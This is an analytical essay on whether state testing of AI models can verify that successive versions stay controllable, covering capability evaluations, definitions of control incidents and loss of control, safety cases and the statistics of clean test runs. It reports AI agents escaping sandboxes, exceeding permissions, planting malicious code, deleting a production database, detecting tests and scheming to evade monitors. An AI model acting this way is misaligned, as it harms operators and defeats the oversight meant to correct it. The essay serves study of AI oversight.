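# Government assessment of AI model capabilities, and whether it can verify that successive models stay controllable

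## The question and the argument behind it

Governments assess advanced AI models by testing them, or by requiring others to test them, to learn what the models can do and what dangers they pose. In the United States and the United Kingdom, this testing relies on agreements with developers, while in China and the European Union it relies largely on legal requirements. Much of it covers abilities that clearly affect security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A harder question is whether such tests can also show that a model is controllable, and that the stronger versions that replace it every few months will be too. A model is controllable if the people responsible for it can direct, restrict, correct, stop and withdraw it.

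### How developers make, test and replace a model

A developer builds a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of material as the training process adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters. In post-training, the developer trains the model further to behave as a useful assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models describes both stages and mentions the "snapshots" of a model that the company saves during training, which are more commonly called checkpoints. The developer tests one or more late checkpoints, adds safeguards, releases the result, and starts on the successor.

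Anthropic's Claude Mythos line went through this cycle quickly in 2026. Mythos Preview was released in early April to a strictly limited group of users, as *Behold Mythos!* recounts. The first update, on 9 June, brought Mythos 5 and a public version called Fable 5. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had said that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release. Version 5.1 followed on 1 September with adjusted safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported, and version 5.2 followed in November.

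A safeguard is a barrier that a developer builds into a model or around it to prevent certain uses. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights and therefore the same underlying ability. Fable has extra classifiers, programs that screen exchanges and block those that look dangerous, while vetted customers can get Mythos with some safeguards relaxed. Anyone who removed Fable's classifiers would have something close to Mythos without further training.

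A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in the November update, when capability rose and the propensity to escape a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, fell. In an Anthropic test described in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that it had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping. Mythos 5 tried to access credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos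 5.2 in 3.1%. The safeguards also changed, and in early data Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is probably weaker evidence than it looks. Both 5.2 models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

A model alone only produces output. The scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and the ability to act in steps, turns it into an agent that can run programs or search the web. A better scaffold or more computation per answer can make the same weights more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques of this kind, applied after the initial training. Here, "model iteration" therefore means any change that yields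 a new version of a model or system: further training, new tools, more computation per answer, or a successor model.

Product names don't reliably distinguish one iteration of a model from the next. About a month after the launch of Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested a newer checkpoint with the same name. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that this checkpoint completed both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It solved one of them, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

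The testers are the model's developer, state bodies such as UK AISI, and independent evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do unaided. The developer does most of the testing. Anthropic, for example, ran the majority of its evaluations of version 5.1 in-house. Outside testers may receive different iterations of a model, for instance with and without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. UK AISI, METR and another outside tester, Frontier Design, all examined the model underlying version 5.2 before its release.

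### Two reasons for a state to test models

A government may want to measure AI models to improve them or to learn of dangers in time. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) contains both aims, a few clauses apart. The State Council, the executive branch of China's central government, issued it in August 2025 as a set of "Opinions", which in China are instructions to ministries and provinces. It is chiefly a plan for spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Its targets include an adoption rate above 70% for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and above 90% by 2030.

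Clause 7 is about making models stronger. It covers new architectures, more efficient training, the handling of complex tasks and a smoother user experience, and ends by calling for capability assessment systems to promote "effective iterative enhancement". Assessment here is part of a development loop of measuring a model, finding its weaknesses, training it and measuring it again. The English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* has "effective iterative improvement" and does not specify what should improve. The Chinese text, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), specifies the capabilities of models.

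The Opinions turn to risk later, in clauses 13 and 14. In clause 13 the State Council calls for better systems for security assessment and for filing, the registration of AI services with the authorities. Clause 14 covers the dangers of opaque models, false output and algorithmic bias, and provides for forward-looking assessment and for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Clauses 7, 13 and 14 all fall under a heading about basic support capabilities, which may be why readers conflate them. The Opinions mention controllability twice as a general aim, in the opening requirements and in a passage on global cooperation, but neither clause 7 nor clause 14 links it to a test. The State Council has not promised that capability assessment will keep models controllable, so anyone who infers this has to supply the reasoning.

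Both aims also appear in Chinese policy outside the Opinions. A national standard from six months earlier, the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025), groups its metrics under understanding and generation, which measure how well a model performs. A guideline on AI metrology, the science of measurement, followed in May 2026. The market regulator sees it as a turn towards quality and foundational capabilities, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026). *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) says the national plan for 2026–2030 calls for risk management throughout an AI system's life, alongside the push for adoption. A May 2026 policy on AI agents names "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

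The United States has a similar mixture. The mission of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, includes evaluating capabilities that may threaten national security, comparing American and rival systems, and working to secure American dominance in international standards. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI".

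It makes sense to share staff and methods between the two purposes, since a good test of hacking ability is useful for both. Problems start when officials expect a system designed for improvement to control risk. That expectation is tempting for a government that would rather not regulate heavily. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for example, considers a highly effective evaluation ecosystem critical to China's attempt to advance frontier safety without heavy-handed intervention. Whether such an ecosystem could control risk depends on what its evaluations measure.

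If an assessment measures only what clause 7 calls for, a high score is good news and the natural response is to release the model. But the same score can also be a warning. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% at finding known flaws, which is a selling point to a firm that wants its software repaired and a reason for caution to an agency that protects power grids and worries about hacking. An assessment system needs a rule for which interpretation applies and who acts on it, while a programme of improvement doesn't.

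Such a system would also leave out much of what control depends on. It would record what the model can do, but not necessarily what it tends to do, whether its safeguards work, or whether anyone could shut it down. Low capability scores do offer some reassurance about control, because a model that cannot find software flaws will not escape through one it has found, but the purpose of the programme is to raise those scores. Each successful round of improvement under clause 7 also produces a new model, for which the previous risk findings may no longer be true, and so creates more work under clause 14.

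### The argument in five premises

The claim under examination runs from "the state has assessed this model" to "the model line stays controllable", where the line is the model together with its successors. Spelled out, it needs these premises:

1. The state gets the relevant model in time.
2. The state can act on a bad result.
3. The state's tests find what the model can do.
4. Those findings settle whether the model is controllable.
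5. The result still holds for the next version.

The argument needs all five. Each rules out a different way the conclusion could be false even if the state tested honestly, so strength in one does not make up for a gap in another.

The first premise has two parts. The relevant model is the one whose control is in question, which may be an unguarded version that the developer uses internally. Testing a weaker or more heavily guarded related model is no substitute. "In time" means while the developer can still change the model or hold it back. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested Mythos 5. However good its methods were, the institute could not use them to examine version 5.1 while Anthropic could still change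 the launch.

Premise 2 is that, after a bad result, someone can delay the release, demand a stronger safeguard, restrict who can use the model or have it withdrawn. Ticong reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 went only to selected US organisations after a review by the US government, so a state's findings can have such consequences. Open-weight models are different because anyone can download their parameters. CAISSI, under its earlier name CAISI, assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released with open weights in June 2026. If the assessment had found something alarming, neither Z.ai nor any government could have recalled the copies. A state that can only observe a model gains knowledge of it, but not the control that the argument's conclusion is about.

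The third premise is that the tests bring out the most a model can do, including abilities that appear only occasionally. The "Cooling Tower" result illustrates how easily testers could miss such an ability. If the true success rate is 30%, a tester who makes two independent attempts has about an even chance of seeing no success, and may then report that the model lacks the ability. Without this premise, a clean report could mean either that the model is harmless or that the test was weak.

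Even a complete inventory of a model's abilities would not establish premise 4, the step from ability to control. That premise could be true because the model is too weak to defeat any attempt to stop it, or because the state's findings also cover behaviour, safeguards and the means of shutting the model down. State tests do sometimes catch behaviour. UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and in one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. A person prevented harm by rejecting the code, but the institute could not have learned from an inventory of the model's skills whether that person would be paying attention. Anthropic also changed its own judgement for reasons other than capability scores. For version 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing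 uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Premise 5 extends the result from the version tested, a single checkpoint with one scaffold and one set of safeguards, to everything that comes after it. In the Mythos line, each version's sandbox figure would have predicted the next one poorly, though it would have erred on the side of caution. Other measures got worse. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its recent models, and somewhat more prone to give undesirable answers to single harmful requests. If this premise fails, the state has at best established that one version was controllable when tested, and by then the developer may already be training its replacement.

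## What it means for a model to be controllable

To show that a model is controllable, a tester would have to confirm five things, all observable at least in principle: the model stays within its assigned task, it obeys an order to stop, it accepts correction, people can restrict what it reaches, and people can roll it back to an earlier version or withdraw it. A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. Several depend less on the model than on the software around it and the organisation running it, so testers who receive only the model cannot check them.

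### The five parts

An agent stays within its task if it does the job by means the operator would accept. To test this, an evaluator sets a job with a forbidden shortcut and counts how often the agent takes it, as Anthropic did with its weakened sandbox. The result mainly measures the model's propensities. Technical permissions enforce only part of the boundary, because the same permission often serves both allowed and forbidden ends. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place an order. If a single shop account allows both, only the model's propensities keep it from ordering.

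An operator can stop a model by telling it to halt, which relies on a property of the model, or by ending its process whether or not the model cooperates, which relies on a property of the system. A tester should try both, first giving the order in the middle of a long task, then ending the process and checking that no copy or scheduled job carries on. Ending the process can be hard because agents can have access to many tools and connected services. Isolating one machine may therefore not contain them, as participants in a NIST workshop pointed out in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The operator may also have to revoke the agent's credentials. Someone also has to notice the problem in time, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from the same workshop that agent failures may unfold faster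 than people can react.

A model accepts correction if its developer can change its behaviour through further training or new instructions, and the change holds in situations that the training did not cover. An evaluator can test this by comparing the model's behaviour on new cases before and after the change. Whether a model accepts correction depends on both the model and the developer's training methods. This is probably the hardest of the five parts of controllability to observe, because a model that behaves well only when it predicts that it will be checked would look corrected.

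Restriction means limiting the files, networks, accounts and money a model can access. It is a property of the system the model runs in, and evaluators test it by attacking the barriers. How well a barrier holds also depends on the model, since a successor that is better at finding software flaws may get through one that stopped its predecessor.

Rollback and withdrawal depend mostly on the developer, which must have kept the earlier version, must still control every copy of the current one, and must have given someone the authority to switch. An inspector could check this with a timed drill in which the developer restores the previous version. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a largely Beijing-based group, recommends keeping options for human takeover, reduced functionality, rollback and shutdown wherever harm could be widespread and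 hard to reverse. Few governments seem ready to require this. Of the 24 countries in the group's survey, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for risk mitigation, permission constraints and control over deployment.

### Controllable by whom

The developer, the customer and the state have different means of control. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can retrain the model, restore an older version or withdraw it. A customer chooses the task, grants permissions and can stop its own agents, but usually cannot retrain the model or bring back a version that the developer has retired. The state normally has none of these powers directly and acts through laws and contracts that bind the developer and the customer, unless it runs the model on its own machines.

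In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memorandum from the independent evaluator Apollo Research, Pistillo and Stix (2025) note that a model can follow its developer's intentions and still conflict with those of the government agency using it. For instance, a developer's rules on privacy and severe harm might lead the model to refuse work on intelligence gathering or offensive hacking. The developer would see the refusal as evidence that its control works, while the agency would see a model that disobeyed an order.

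*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, offers an analogy from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it finances, trains or equips the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" of a particular act requires proof that the state ordered that act. By analogy, a developer that trains and equips a model has something like overall control of it, and a user who gives a specific order has effective control over what follows from that order. An agent that goes beyond its orders could then be under the developer's overall control while nobody has effective control of what it is doing.

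A state that wants assurance that a model is controllable needs to know whether the developer can stop and withdraw the model, and whether the state can make the developer do so.

### Weakness, alignment, security and self-reliance

A weak model may look controllable only because it is not capable enough to resist control, and this limitation shrinks as the developer improves the model. A successful shutdown test on a weak model is therefore little evidence that a stronger successor can be shut down.

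Controllability is different from alignment, which means having the goals that people intended. A misaligned model can still be controllable if its operator watches what it does and can stop it. An aligned model can be uncontrollable, for example if it runs on thousands of machines that nobody can reach, or if it ignores a stop order because it judges that finishing the job would serve its developer better. In practice, though, misalignment can weaken control, because a misaligned model may hide the behaviour that would lead staff to switch it off. Pistillo and Stix warn about such scheming, in which a model pursues misaligned goals while hiding its aims or abilities.

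Security concerns protection from outsiders. NIST's entry for *security incident*, the official US glossary definition, covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data, and breaches of security policy. A system can be secure in this sense and still be uncontrollable, because an agent with valid credentials can do damage without any intruder. An obedient system can also be insecure, in which case it will obey anyone who steals it.

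Chinese policy uses the word 可控, "controllable", in two senses. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 uses it in the sense discussed here, calling for AI to be made safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, as quoted in a report on AI risk governance by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2024). The industrial-policy phrase 自主可控, "independently controllable", concerns whether China could keep building and running a system if foreign suppliers cut off chips or software. A model trained entirely on Chinese chips could therefore meet the industrial-policy standard even if it ignored every order to stop.

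### The American definition of a control incident

The most detailed official definition comes from three US agencies: NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 16 October 2026 they published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence" (SI). ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order directs agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence", so it doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

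According to the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures for defining the scope of the task or ensuring human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but posed an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. The agencies contrast control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, with cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both if an agent breaks into someone else's network.

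An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Actions caused by an attacker's instructions therefore count as instructed, whether the attacker used prompt injection (planting commands in material the agent will read) or a backdoor (deliberately building a model to misbehave on cue). For example, it is a control incident if an agent deletes a company's records on its own initiative to free up disk space, but not if it deletes them because of a command hidden in an email.

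The rule separates two problems because they have different remedies. An agent that strays needs better training or tighter limits, while a hijacked one needs protection from attackers. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga objects that the rule creates a blind spot. The objection is fair, because an operator whose agent obeys any stranger's email has lost control of it. The ordinary cybersecurity definition should still catch most such cases, but a count of control incidents alone will understate how often operators lose control. The rule also requires investigators to establish the cause, which may be difficult when an AI system responds differently to similar conditions and they cannot reproduce the event.

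The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practice | Examples of what operators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Grant the least access necessary, use single-use infrastructure, allow only listed network connections |
| Prepare | 2. Get staff and organisation ready | Score severity, run drills, use independent external auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watch the model, its scaffold, the host machine and the network; place "canaries", or tripwires, outside the permitted area |
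| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Attack the monitors in tests and keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect and analyse evidence | Preserve weights, checkpoints, logs and rejected actions |
| Respond | 6. Limit or shut down the activity | Stop the affected runs, pause similar agents, revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
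| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Notify third parties whose systems the agent compromised |
| Report | 9. Notify the government | Meet legal duties, then share incidents and near-misses voluntarily |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Almost everything here concerns the system and the organisation rather than the model. The agencies advise operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, and to design controls that do not rely on the model's obedience. The main exception is part of practice 7, which says that recovery from an incident during training should neither reinforce the behaviour that caused it nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Simply penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving might teach it to avoid the monitor.

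The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying the practices are meant particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk, non-public systems. Companies that only deploy agents may also use the practices, but they are not the main audience.

### Governability and loss of control

The US Defense Department's 2020 AI principles require systems to be "governable". Pistillo and Stix summarise this as the deploying agency keeping the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The full principle also includes the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. A separate principle, reliability, covers whether the system dependably does what its designers built it to do. Pistillo and Stix propose testing governability by attacking the control measures and by examining whether the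 model can and would evade oversight.

"Loss of control" usually refers to something more drastic than a control incident. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is non-binding guidance that two bodies under the country's internet regulator released in September 2025. The text that Tsinghua CISS reproduces describes loss of control as a scenario in which AI may in future make sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence, acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. A tester could look for self-copying or the acquisition of resources, but there is no accepted test for self-awareness, and a system could escape control without being self-aware.

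Tsinghua CISS found no established definition of loss of control in the Chinese literature and proposed that it occurs when a system fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, or when humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. This definition is easier to apply but very broad, since an ordinary malfunction could meet the first condition. The Framework also uses the term for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons to extremists through AI. This is a loss of control over information, which could happen even with a model that follows every instruction.

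The Framework's countermeasures are more concrete than its scenario. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a principle that humans should retain final decision-making authority, and to two mechanisms for extreme situations, "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", both of which an inspector could test.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines loss of control as the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. These abilities correspond closely to a model staying within its task, accepting correction and obeying a stop order. The definition does not separately mention withdrawing copies that others already hold. Because the Code defines loss of control as a risk, a developer may have to address it before anything has gone wrong.

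The International AI Safety Report 2026 defines loss of control more narrowly than the American practices define a control incident. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the report uses the term when one or more AI systems operate beyond anyone's control and regaining control is expensive or impossible. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists the ability to evade oversight and to carry out long-term plans among the preconditions. If an agent slipped its limits for an hour before an engineer shut it down, that would not count as loss of control, although it could well be a control incident under the American practices. A country could therefore record dozens of control incidents and truthfully report that no loss of control has occurred.

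### Four test cases

The definitions give different answers for the same systems. The first case below assumes that the operator can still switch off the server.

| Case | US control incident? | Governable in the US defence sense? | Loss of control under the EU Code? | Loss of control in the Safety Report? | Loss of control in Framework 2.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model that ignores stop orders | Probably not, unless its actions are significant | Yes | In part: direction fails, shutdown works | No | No |
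| Strong model that has obeyed every order so far | No | Unproven | The risk may exist | No | The risk may exist |
| Agent that completes its task by exceeding its permissions | Yes, if significant and no attacker directed it | Yes, if staff notice and can stop it | In part: direction fails | No | No |
| Obedient open-weight model that nobody can recall | No | Yes, for an agency running its own copy | Unclear | No | Not in the main scenario, but the passage on weapons knowledge may apply |

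The weak model disobeys, but its operator still has it under control. Most of the definitions would count it as controllable, which seems right for the present version. The EU wording is ambiguous about whether losing one of the three abilities is enough to count as losing control. The question would rarely arise in practice, because the Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The danger is that a developer keeps the same disobedience in a more capable successor.

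A strong model's clean record is evidence only about the kinds of orders it has already received. If it has obeyed all 300 stop orders it was given, we can be 95% confident that it refuses fewer than about 1% of such orders. That estimate may not apply to an order to shut down permanently, or to one given when the model could evade it unnoticed. Controllability includes what the model would do in those situations and whether the operator could stop it if it refused, and neither can be determined from a list of past incidents.

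The third agent might, for example, finish a software repair by using an administrator's password that it found on a server. The user may be very pleased with the repair, but this can still be a control incident under the American definition because the agent breached the operator's limits. The answer is less clear under the Tsinghua proposal, since the agent pursued the intended objective and departed only from the intended method.

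An agent can also do damage without exceeding its technical permissions. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026 an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database along with its backups. The chief executive said that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation, so the restriction had failed before the agent did anything. The word "implicit" in the American definition matters for such cases, because an operator rarely writes down that an agent must not destroy the company's data.

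An open-weight model may follow every instruction, and whoever runs a copy can stop that copy. By the Safety Report's standard, such a model is under control because someone is in charge of each copy. But no one can stop all the copies, and a criminal can retrain one to remove its safeguards. Tests of the model's behaviour can't measure whether every copy can be withdrawn. A developer or a state can control every copy only until the weights are published.

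## What it would take to verify control

### Measuring, verifying and assuring

Measuring a model means recording what it did under stated conditions. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 tried to reach outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. To verify that figure, an outsider would have to check it without relying on Anthropic's word, for instance by running the same scenarios on the same version and reading the logs. Even a verified figure would not show that the model is safe to use. Assurance means arguing, from this and other evidence, that the risk is acceptable in a particular use, given how often the model will have similar opportunities and what barriers will be in place.

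Outsiders can seldom verify the claims that matter most. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidential inversion". Researchers who report an ordinary result in image recognition usually publish their code, weights and test set. A developer that describes its model as a low risk to critical infrastructure typically publishes only the conclusion and a vague account of the method. Claims about control have the same gap. If a developer reports that its model resists 99% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its rules), an outsider needs the prompts, the rules, the scoring criteria and the exact checkpoint to rerun the test. Developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the criteria.

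Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require authors to publish this material where that is safe, or else show it to a confidential panel or approved auditors. Authors who can do neither would have to weaken their claim, and could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. A conference can enforce this only on the papers it accepts, while many safety claims appear in developers' own documents. A regulator could apply the same rule to those documents.

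Rerunning a test will expose a wrong number, but it won't show whether the test measured the right thing. To address this, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "validity case," which requires more than a completed documentation checklist. The assessor asks whether the target is clearly defined, whether the measurements support the claim, and which assumptions rule out other explanations.

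### What a clean test record can support

One success proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures don't prove that it can't, because a better prompt might succeed. Testers can disprove the claim that a model always stops when ordered to by finding one order it ignores, but they can't prove the claim, however many orders it obeys. They can only put an upper limit on how often the model is likely to disobey.

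Suppose a model fails with the same probability *p* on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 stop orders, all obeyed, give an upper bound of about 1%.

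| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failures per run | Daily failures not excluded, at 10 million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

A thousand clean runs are compatible with anything from no failures to 30,000 a day on a busy service. To support an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate, a tester needs about 3 million clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, and the tester needs roughly 1.7 million more clean runs to bring it back to one in a million.

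How low the rate has to be depends on the harm. Ten agents a day ignoring a stop order while formatting a spreadsheet might be tolerable, but ten a day copying themselves to outside servers would not be.

An average failure rate can be badly misleading when someone is attacking the model. If each attempt to get a model to break its limits has a 0.3% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their real chances are probably higher.

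### When test runs do not resemble use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that runs are independent and drawn from the same mix of situations as real use. Evaluations often violate both conditions. A tester may get 1,000 runs by repeating 50 scenarios 20 times each. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, this is closer to 50 trials than to 1,000, and the upper bound is about 6% rather than 0.3%.

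Testing an unrepresentative mix of scenarios can be a bigger problem than testing too few. Suppose a model always misbehaves when it finds an unattended administrator's password, which happens in one of every 10,000 real runs. A tester who samples 1,000 runs at random from real use has about a 90% chance of never seeing the problem, even though it would occur 1,000 times a day on a service with 10 million daily runs. A tester who writes the scenarios by hand and doesn't think to include such a password will miss the problem no matter how many runs they do.

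*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways in which use can differ from testing. Users may collectively put far more effort into jailbreaks than the testers did. A model's preferences may drift when it runs for longer than any test lasted. The most serious problem for statistical estimates is that a model may behave well until it detects a real opportunity to misbehave, in which case more runs of the same test add almost no evidence.

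Software engineers ran into these limits long ago. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether testing could establish the reliability of life-critical software, such as flight controls, where the target may be one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would still take 34 years. Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written versions of a program and using the majority output. The calculated failure rate is then very low, but only if the versions fail independently, and demonstrating that independence is as infeasible as testing for the original target. The same problem arises when a developer uses one AI model to monitor another, particularly if the two learned from similar data.

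Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking how much confidence a test without failures justifies. If the tester starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, then after *t* hours without failure, the probability of another *s* hours without failure is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is therefore a 50% chance of another 1,000, and only about a 9% chance of another 10,000. Anyone much more confident than that must be relying on something besides the test, such as knowledge of the design.

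Unlike Butler and Finelli, AI testers can run huge numbers of copies of a model cheaply. At a dollar a run, 3 million short tests would be well within a large developer's budget. Long tasks in realistic surroundings cost more, and someone has to check the results. But money would not make the tests representative, and testers may have to start the count again for a new version of the model.

### Safety cases

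Engineers therefore combine tests with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a stated setting. Six British industries use them. Clymer and colleagues propose a version for AI in which the developer describes the whole system, including its software and human staff, and names the unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the server. The developer then justifies its assumptions about the setting and assesses each part of the system alone and in combination. A regulator or other evaluator judges the case.

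Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the whole period of use. Suppose the period is 100 days, with 10 million runs a day, and a single bad run could cause the catastrophe. The failure rate would then have to be below one in a trillion per run. Supporting that rate only by counting runs without a failure would take about 3 trillion of them, so the argument has to rest mostly on other grounds.

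One option is to argue that the model is unable to cause the harm. A red team, acting as attackers, lists the ways the model or its users could cause it. The team then designs proxy tasks that the model would have to be able to do to cause the harm, and shows that the model fails them even after training on human demonstrations. The developer must also show that this training reliably brings out hidden ability, that the model will not acquire the ability during use, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the model.

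None of this is easy to show, so Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, meaning that the model should fail at tasks much easier than the dangerous one. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was so far from being able to cause a catastrophe that a few mistakes in the test would hardly have mattered. This kind of argument gets weaker as models improve, and it is already hard to make about the hacking ability of a model that rediscovers 89.6% of known software flaws.

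If a model could cause the harm, the developer can instead argue that it can be trusted not to. The developer then has to show that the model behaves as intended wherever testers can reliably judge its behaviour, including under attack, and that it will keep doing so in use. Rare failures are a serious obstacle, for the statistical reasons above. Clymer and colleagues suggest designing the system so that several AI systems would have to misbehave at once to cause a catastrophe. The developer could then measure how often individual systems misbehave and try to rule out common causes, such as an agent and its monitors colluding. Clymer and colleagues expect that making a conservative argument of this kind for advanced systems will require fundamental research advances.

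What they call a control argument falls between the two. It claims that the model cannot cause the harm given the barriers around it. This covers only part of controllability, mainly restriction. It also depends on the model's limits, since the red team must be at least as good at evading the barriers as the model is. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) concludes that such claims become difficult to justify once a system's abilities are comparable to those of human experts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and later ones will need something else. The stakes will probably be higher by then.

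A safety case needs scrutiny because the developer who writes it wants to release the model. Clymer and colleagues recommend that evaluators also review a "risk case" arguing that the model is unsafe. They also recommend that auditors keep checking the safety case after release and revoke the certification if new evidence undermines it.

### The assumptions behind an evaluation

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published two papers in late 2024 on how much evaluations can contribute to such arguments. *Declare and Justify* starts from the usual inference that a model is safe to deploy if it fails the proxy tasks. For an existing model, this inference requires three assumptions: the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, a model that fails the proxy could not do the real task, and the evaluators have brought out enough of the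 model's ability.

Developers also use evaluations to decide whether it is safe to train a stronger model. They look for precursors, lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. This requires versions of the same three assumptions and four more. The precursors must be necessary for the dangerous abilities. The gap between the two must be wide enough for a test to fall within it. Evaluators must track everything that makes models more capable, including better algorithms and data. They must also be able to turn this information into accurate forecasts.

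Barnett and Thiergart think that some of these assumptions could be justified for misuse by people. Evaluators then only have to be better than attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work, and a developer can help by giving them a version without safeguards that attackers can't obtain. If the danger is a model acting on its own, evaluators have to get it to perform near the limit of its abilities, and may have to anticipate strategies that no human would think of. The same tests can therefore give a government decent evidence about misuse but poor evidence about control.

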